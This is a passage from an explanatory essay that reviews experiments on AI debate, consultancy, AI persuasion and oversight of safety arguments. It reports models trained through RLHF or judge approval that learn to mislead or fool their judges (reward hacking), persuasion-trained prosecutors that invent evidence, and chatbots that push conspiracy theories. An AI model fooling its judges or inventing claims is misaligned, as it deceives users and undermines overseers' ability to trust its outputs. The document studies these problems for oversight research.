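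The same team thought that judges might need to see each side answer the other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) they had writers add counter-arguments. Judges gave the right answer 74.8% of the time with quotations alone, 72.8% after also reading arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments as well. These differences could be due to chance. The researchers also graded a sample of the arguments and gave higher marks to those for right answers, so the better arguments tended to support the truth even though reading the arguments did not measurably help the judges.

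Michael and his co-authors then hid the story from the judges completely. Their debaters, most of them members of New York University's debate team, could read the story and quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

Because the stories were fiction, judges had almost no prior knowledge to rely on, and nearly all of them started close to 50%. An accuracy of 84% therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 5 (0.84/0.16). Someone who gave a claim a 20% chance should raise that to about 57% after learning that its defender had won such a debate. By comparison, the higher-rated of two forecasting rationales accompanied the more accurate forecast only 52% to 56% of the time.

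This experiment may have succeeded where the earlier ones failed because its debates were longer, its judges had no access to the story, and they could ask questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) attributes this explanation to Michael and his co-authors.

The benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the student debaters. Judges were then right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, mainly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Judges' accuracy against a weak advocate may therefore not hold against a more skilled one.

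A few months later, another experiment showed that AI debaters could help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. The debate result is close to the 89% people scored in an earlier study when they could read the stories. AI judges did worse, scoring 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions.

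Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when the speakers become more persuasive. They had an AI model write several versions of each argument, then used another model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. They measured persuasiveness by how often the judge chose a debater's answer, averaged over debates in which it defended the right answer and debates in which it defended the wrong one. From these results they calculated Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A debater with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ with probability

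1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Each debater got one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The first was higher, and the gap grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. Judges therefore became more accurate. In consultancies the opposite happened, and more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

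This is unusually direct evidence that persuasive skill can help or hinder judges in finding the truth, depending on whether an equally skilled opponent answers. A single author's book about 2040 is closer to a consultancy, where no opponent answers.

### What the hidden text contributes

Judges have a lot to learn because they can't see the story, and some of what they learn is certain to be true because genuine quotations are marked. But quotations alone can't explain the advantage of debate. Michael's judges did worse in consultancies than in debates, even though they saw more of the story in consultancies (an average of 5.8%, against 3.5% in debates).

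A dishonest consultant can quote at length while leaving out the passage that matters. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply it. A claim is also more credible when the opponent doesn't challenge it, so a debater needs fewer quotations to establish a point.

Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of debates with wrong verdicts, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 33% the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind. Practice might reduce both kinds of mistake, but it would also make dishonest debaters better.

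Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, they used AI judges on nine sets of questions. Some sets came with a text that only the debaters could read. In the others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was often a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on every set. When there was a hidden text, judges also did clearly better with debate than alone, although judges who could read the text themselves did at least as well. Without a hidden text, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

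Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably an easy opponent for debate to beat, since the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. They also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Judges were then about equally likely to believe it whether its choice was right or wrong, so its persuasiveness had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gave them almost no evidence about which answer was correct. In the corresponding debates, judges were much better at noticing when the AI had chosen the wrong answer and only slightly worse at accepting right ones.

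Hearing both sides can even do harm when people already know most of the answers, as Palta and colleagues found with their common-sense questions. Readers of forecasts about 2040 don't know the answer, and a debate could teach them relevant facts, but no hidden text contains the answer.

### Judges who already have a view

Most people already have opinions about vaccines and AI, and Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe what they want to hear. Two later studies took this into account when choosing judges.

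Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The AI model GPT-4o presented arguments on 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

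For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known facts about science and technology. One item asks whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three statements of up to 100 words, and no text was hidden from the judges. The study includes 507 human judgments, but its main comparison uses only 92 from debates and 80 from consultancies. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancies.

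The table shows the accuracy of each group of judges in both studies. In the study of science and technology, "right" and "wrong" refer to what judges believed about the general topic, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

| Questions | Judges' starting view | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
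| COVID-19 | Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Science and technology | Right | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Science and technology | Wrong | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Debate improved accuracy in every group. Mainstream and sceptical judges began with almost the same accuracy on COVID-19, probably because a general opinion about the pandemic is little help in judging how well cloth masks filter particles. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptical judges more accurate, and it isn't clear why.

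The COVID-19 consultancies also give a rough measure of how far a lone adviser's persuasiveness tracks truth. The consultant changed the judge's mind in 74.7% of sessions when it contradicted a judge who was wrong, and in 50.7% when it contradicted a judge who was right. The ratio is about 1.5, which would justify raising a probability from 20% to 27%. The judges' confidence went well beyond that. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

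### How good is 57.6%?

The 16-point gain in the study by Carro and colleagues looks large partly because the judges started below chance, at 41%. The researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a wrong belief about the general topic, and wrote the false statements to fit that belief. Random guessing would have raised the judges' accuracy to 50%. Their score after the debate, 57.6%, isn't far above that, and with 92 judges the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 68%. Judges who began with a wrong belief still scored below 50% after the debate.

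Judges' changes of mind after debates are more encouraging. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only four switched the other way, whereas tossing coins would have produced about 27 switches to the right answer and 19 to the wrong one. After consultancies, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

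The study has more evidence on debate than the main comparison uses. Two other groups of judges also read debates and answered again before discussing them. Including these groups brings the total to 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is smaller than in the main comparison, but the final accuracy is clearly better than chance.

The best result, 65.3% correct, came from weighted voting. After the experiment, the researchers sorted 216 of the judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and gave more weight to the more confident judges' votes. A simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time.

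Voting improves accuracy even if nobody judges any better. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is about 63% when p is 58.6%. This is almost exactly what the simple vote achieved. But voting magnifies errors in the same way. If each judge is right only 41% of the time, the majority is right about 37% of the time. A large audience that finds one essay about 2040 more convincing is therefore better evidence than a single reader only if individual readers tend to be right in the first place.

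Discussion did not make the judges more accurate. In the group that discussed the debate for up to ten minutes, accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Confidence was more useful, as judges in the debate and discussion groups who put theirs at 75 or more were right 74% of the time.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from the debates.

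### When the AI is usually right

Debate and consultancy experiments make the AI defend the wrong answer half the time, but people who ask an AI model a question usually expect it to be right. To study this situation, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that it was right most of the time but not always. Half the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. This made them more accurate on the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, but not overall.

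In a second study, participants searched online for evidence about GPT-4's answers, and some also received research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who talked to an AI model did better than either the model or people working alone. Some of that success probably came from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. This advantage will shrink as models become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

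Following the judge of a debate instead of an AI model makes sense only if the debates are more reliable than the model. Suppose the model is right on 75 of 100 questions, and a judge who hears a debate picks the right answer 70% of the time, whichever side the model is on. On average, the judge will decide against the model on 17.5 of the 25 questions it got wrong, but also on 22.5 of the 75 it got right. When the two disagree, the model is right 56% of the time, so overruling it would lower accuracy. For forecasts about 2040, nobody knows how reliable either the debates or the model would be.

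### Style and conviction

Style can sway judges even when they hear both sides. In an experiment with 369 participants, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that presentation alone shifted verdicts by about 9 percentage points, whichever side was right (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*).

An AI model's own opinions may affect how persuasive it is. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions without agreed answers, so it could not measure accuracy. Most were moral dilemmas, and some were public controversies, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers first recorded which side each of four AI models consistently took, then had the models argue both sides before an AI judge. The models won more often when they defended the side they had taken. But when another AI model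 compared the arguments directly, it tended to give higher marks to those that went against the debater's own view, especially for clarity and relevance.

The arguments rated higher in quality were therefore less persuasive, which is another reason not to use one as a measure of the other. The advantage of arguing for one's own view helps judges find the truth only if that view is correct. If training leads an AI model to a mistaken forecast about 2040, that may be the forecast it defends most persuasively.

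### How these questions differ from forecasts

The experiments that measured accuracy all used questions with settled answers. Irving and colleagues note that it is useless to debate whether a coin has landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. A forecast is harder still, because the event hasn't happened yet. One item in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues involves a forecast, the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate that there will be between 2,000 and 5,000 working quantum computers by 2030. Judges only had to decide what McKinsey had estimated, not whether the estimate is right, which no debate can settle yet.

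Debaters in the most successful experiments could quote evidence that settled the question. People arguing about 2040 can quote past trends and base rates. An opponent can expose a false figure or point out an omitted counterexample, so debate could well improve the factual parts of a forecast. But two sides that quote only true facts can still disagree about what will happen, because the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet.

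The method of repeatedly halving a claim until the judge can check one step also fails when the steps involve chance. Irving and colleagues explain that it works for a calculation in which each step determines the next. If each step involves luck, a dishonest debater can choose a plausible outcome every time and still reach an extremely unlikely result. The opponent can't point to a false step because there isn't one. A long scenario about AI or war can mislead in the same way, by being plausible at each step but very unlikely as a whole.

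Judges in these experiments also had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, while a good forecast is a probability. If a war has a 30% chance of happening, neither "it will happen" nor "it won't" is an accurate forecast. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack only points stated too confidently. They add that this needs testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

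If two debaters argue over whether the chance of that war is 30% or 60%, a single outcome can't show whether the judge chose correctly. Researchers could start with many questions that resolve within months, as the ACE organisers did, and check whether the winning debater usually has the better Brier score. If the winner had the better score 58.6% of the time, researchers would need about 260 independent questions for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from coin-tossing.

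## What happens when AI systems are trained to persuade?

Training an AI system to persuade can make its arguments more convincing without making them more accurate, and in several experiments accuracy fell. Adding an opponent that attacks the system's answers during training can prevent much of this harm, but researchers have shown this mainly on mathematics problems, and only after restricting the opponent. Most of the AI debaters described so far were ordinary models instructed to argue. Training is a harder test because it strengthens whatever a judge rewards.

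### Why selection weakens the link

Suppose an argument's persuasiveness, P, is the sum of two independent parts. The truth part, T, comes from evidence that really supports the conclusion. The rhetoric part, R, is everything else that moves an audience, such as length or a confident tone:

P = T + R

If σ_T and σ_R are the spreads (standard deviations) of the two parts, the correlation between persuasiveness and the truth part is

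r = σ_T / √(σ_T² + σ_R²)

If truth and rhetoric have equal spreads, r is .71. If rhetoric's spread is three times as large, r falls to .32, even though the evidence is just as good. Suppose also that the scores are bell-shaped and that the correct side of a dispute is the one with the larger truth part. The more persuasive side is then correct 75% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5.

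The difference is larger when someone picks arguments for their persuasiveness. If σ_T is 1 and the spreads are equal, the most persuasive of 100 arguments beats the average by about 3.5 units, of which about 1.8 come from the truth part. If the spread in rhetoric is three times as large, the lead grows to about 7.9 units, but only about 0.8 comes from the truth part.

Training similarly tries many responses and reinforces those that score well. A model can vary its tone and length almost without limit, but the evidence for any conclusion is limited, so training probably increases variation in rhetoric more than variation in truth. The link between good reasoning and accuracy in ACE may therefore not hold for texts selected for persuasiveness.

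When two equally skilled speakers argue opposite sides, the rhetoric they share cancels out, because the judge responds to the difference between their arguments. If training adds five units of rhetoric to each side, the verdict stays the same. If most of the extra spread came from differences in skill between speakers, matching them for skill would bring the correlation back from .32 toward .71. A real opponent can also expose false claims, which this simple model leaves out.

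However, having an opponent does not remove an advantage that comes from the conclusion itself. Suppose that truth and rhetoric vary equally across debates, but one side's conclusion makes such a good story that the side wins 84% of the time. It will win about 97% of debates when it is right and 71% when it is wrong, so a win is only about 1.4 times as likely if the conclusion is true. A loss is much more informative because it is about 12 times as likely if the conclusion is false.

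The two parts may not be independent either. Training will weaken the link between persuasiveness and truth further than the formula implies if inventing evidence is the easiest way to become more persuasive, but it could strengthen the link if finding better evidence is easier.

### More claims, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was the largest study of this question when it appeared. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to move them toward a chosen stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. They also used an AI model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations,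 and its ratings correlated at .84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

One of their methods closely resembles picking the best of 100 arguments. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind, had the chatbot write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. They also trained models to imitate past persuasive conversations. The table shows the effects of these two methods on openly available models, and the difference between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

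| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Persuasiveness also depended on the model's instructions. Of eight strategies, telling the model to offer plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive, ahead of storytelling and moral appeals. It moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But it also reduced the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions.

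Hackenburg and colleagues think the models persuade mainly by providing a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and for 75% among models trained by AI companies themselves.

The most persuasive combinations of model and method made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 such claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore made roughly three times as many accurate claims per conversation as average, but seven times as many inaccurate ones.

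The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to keep adding claims runs out of accurate ones. If so, developers could make these systems more truthful without making them much less persuasive.

Most political stances have no correct answer, so this study can show whether the supporting claims were accurate but not whether people moved toward the truth.

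### A follow-up against expert debaters

A second study found the same pattern with newer models and more skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's attitudes by 8.3 points on average, while the AI models moved them by about 14.

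The models' messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This is better evidence for the role of information than the 2025 correlations, because the researchers changed the amount of information themselves. But the restriction also gave people more time to think between messages, which may explain part of the result.

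The total number of claims a speaker made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate correlated only .05 with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Readers of forecasting rationales similarly favored longer ones.

Among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Several researchers worked on both studies, and no independent team seems to have repeated either one.

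### Persuasion toward true and false beliefs

AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Since 2024, several experiments have found that people believe a conspiracy theory less after discussing it with an AI model. *Just the Facts* (2026) links the larger reductions to factual argument and finds that rapport and storytelling mattered little. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that such conversations worked even soon after two major crises, when there was not yet much evidence to rebut the theories. One possible reason is that there was little evidence for the theories either, so general appeals to critical thinking were enough.

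*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the truth gave the AI an advantage. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers explicitly allowed the last three models in the table to invent evidence.

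| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the models moved people toward false beliefs about as effectively as toward true ones, so the size of the shift was almost no evidence of which side was right. In the first experiment, people even rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than those against them.

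Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories from 23% to 6%, and cut the effect of those arguments by more than half. Sometimes GPT-4o argued against the theory instead. GPT-5.2 usually did so even without the instruction, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade that the theory was true. A developer can therefore give true claims a persuasive advantage that listeners' own judgment does not give them.

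Accurate claims could still support false conclusions. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. It could do this by choosing suggestive facts and omitting their context. Someone defending a mistaken forecast can do the same with real trends and precedents.

Arguing for the truth had some advantages. Arguments against the theories were more likely to cause very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard them changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. Corrections also left people believing the theories less than they had at the start, but they require someone to know the answer.

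Truth had a moderate advantage in a quiz with cash rewards. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. People working alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one.

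Accuracy fell more when Claude argued for wrong answers than it rose when Claude argued for right ones, but more people were right to begin with, so more could be misled. If we assume that Claude drove nobody away from the answer it defended, it won over about 41% of those who would otherwise have been wrong and 22% of those who would otherwise have been right. For someone who starts out disagreeing with Claude and ends up convinced, that gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in favor of Claude's answer being correct. These averages combine forecasts with trivia and other questions.

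People can learn to distrust a misleading adviser if they find out the answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss five questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, with an AI assistant. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the assistant 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. When they didn't see the answers, the assistant persuaded them 38% of the time if it was always right and 48% of the time if it was always wrong. Readers of long-range forecasts also have to judge arguments without seeing the answers.

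### Rewarding changes in belief

Unlike selecting persuasive replies, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making it more likely to produce the kinds of responses that earned high rewards. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small AI models as prosecutors in cases from London's main criminal court between 1674 and 1913. Each case had a fixed list of evidence. A larger AI model played the juror, and the prosecutor's reward depended on how far it raised the juror's probability of convicting.

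The training greatly increased persuasiveness. Before training, the smallest prosecutor raised a sceptical juror's probability from 10% to 59% on average. After training, it raised it to 96%. With an average that high, the juror's verdict can hardly have distinguished strong cases from weak ones. The number of invented claims also rose, from about one per case to more than six.

Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from inventing claims. The models often failed to recognise their own false claims when the researchers asked about them, and became worse at this as training continued, so not every invented claim was simply a deliberate lie.

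Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining instructions, examples of honest persuasion and penalties for misleading tactics. They could apply the penalties because each case came with a complete list of evidence. Arguments about 2040 never come with such a list. The juror was also an AI model, and people might have been harder to convince.

### Rewarding a judge's approval

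A developer can train a model to persuade without intending to. Many AI models learn partly from human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people approve of a wrong answer because it looks right, training makes similar answers more likely. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and others, 2024) was an early demonstration that this kind of training can encourage convincing answers with factual flaws.

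This is a form of reward hacking, learning to score well without doing the task better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could prevent reward hacking when the judge is another AI model. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself and did not change during training. The researchers kept the correct answers out of the debate training and used them only to measure its effects.

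When the solver's reward depended only on the judge's approval, its accuracy in mathematics rose to a peak of 72.6%. With further training, the judge approved more of its solutions but fewer were correct, because the solver had learned to fool the judge.

The researchers then added a critic, played by the same model, whose reward rose when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and the solver reached a higher peak of 74.7% and stayed near it. A solver rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed

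(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge's approval and training on the truth.

The two-point gain is modest, and it is less certain than reported because the statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Developers who don't know the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. With a critic, they lose less accuracy if they train too long.

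When the researchers made the judge weaker, the solver fooled it sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic partly made up for the weaker judge. The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training eventually overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. This is a mild test, since a model with a lasting aim of its own might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

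### Why persuading the judge is easier to learn

Learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve problems did. The researchers found this by comparing the model's performance on training problems and unseen ones. They suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. In the selection model's terms, training can increase the rhetoric part on all subjects at once but has to improve the truth part one subject at a time.

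A correct refutation can also fail to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. When they rewarded it for deciding whether a solution was correct, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

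The researchers also had to restrict the critic. In early trials without limits on its messages, it learned to exploit the judge and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers solved this by limiting its criticism to between 50 and 150 words, though a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error. They think training with debate will probably result in a fooled judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

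### When the judge gets worse but the answers improve

A smaller experiment shows that a critic with too much influence can lead the judge to reject correct solutions. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between the accuracies of two other solvers, one trained only on the judge's approval and one trained on the correct answers. But in the longer of their two debate formats, the judge became much less reliable after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. This happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

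The solver could keep improving because a better answer still had a better chance of being accepted, even when rejection was likely. The researchers mainly blame the debate's rules, under which the critic gained only from rejections, had no incentive to be honest and had the last word. These results are preliminary because the team ran each format only once and put more work into the debate instructions than into those for the comparison without a critic.

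Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team used easier problems, which its model could already mostly solve, and then limited how much the model could reason. This may explain why only one team kept its judge reliable, but the teams also used different models and rules, so the cause is uncertain.

A developer who uses debate only to get a better solver may accept an unreliable judge as long as the solver's answers improve. But the result is a problem for anyone who uses the judge's verdict to decide which answer to believe, such as a reader choosing between two forecasts about 2040, because the verdict has become worse evidence.

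It is also unclear how much the critic needs to learn. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) selected the best of many responses instead of retraining the models, on tasks that included programming and formal proofs. More rounds of debate made the judges harder to exploit, but improving the critic along with the solver added little over a fixed critic. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, however, fixed critics did no better than no critic.

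Earlier work used questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. In that setting, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found in 2024 that training the debaters made the judge more accurate. Mathematics is a stricter test because the debaters have no hidden text to quote to the judge, though it is also easier in that each problem has a definite answer and a critic can often point to the exact step that went wrong.

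Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on subjects without definite answers. Without correct answers to compare with the verdicts, neither team would have noticed that its judges were failing. A team that trained a model on forecasts about 2040 would see the judge's approval rise but would have to wait until 2040 to learn whether the forecasts had improved.

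## Can AI be overseen by judging its arguments about the future?

Judging an AI system's arguments can expose errors that people can check today, but it can't show whether a 20-year forecast is right. This matters when a government or company asks an AI system for advice on policy or research whose effects will take decades to appear, and when an AI developer argues in writing that a future system will be safe. In both cases, someone has to accept or reject the argument long before anyone knows the outcome.

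### How reviewers judged one safety argument

Developers already write such arguments, mostly about existing models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. One of its eight main claims is that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It is supported by four claims, each only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they may be weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that recognises when it is being tested could undermine more than one of them at once. Anthropic lists this ability among the argument's limitations.

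In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

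The reviewers therefore accepted the conclusion without accepting much of the argument for it. They relied on limited capability, which evaluators can test in an existing model but which can't support a claim about a much more capable system in 2046.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that were missing from the published version of the report. Someone who read only that version, however carefully, would have formed too favourable a view. A judge in consultancy has the same problem, because a single advocate decides what the judge sees. The reviewers themselves relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it made no redactions.

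In November METR published two assessments based on much wider access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The other was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for it, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can't weigh most of that evidence themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

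Criticism can improve a safety argument. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the published text. But a developer can revise a text until it satisfies a reviewer without making the AI system safer, so reviewers also need to know whether anything besides the text has changed.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that checking companies' arguments is the wrong place to start. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says the companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can form their own views and judge the evaluators. She adds that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months.

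### What a judge needs from a critic

Debate is meant to help judges who can't do all this work themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when it does, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A stronger AI model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic (the same model) agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it would not have chosen, which makes this a fairer comparison than most earlier ones.

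The table shows how much debate improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
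| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them.

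Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. Five pairings are also very few, and the first result in the table is sensitive to the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

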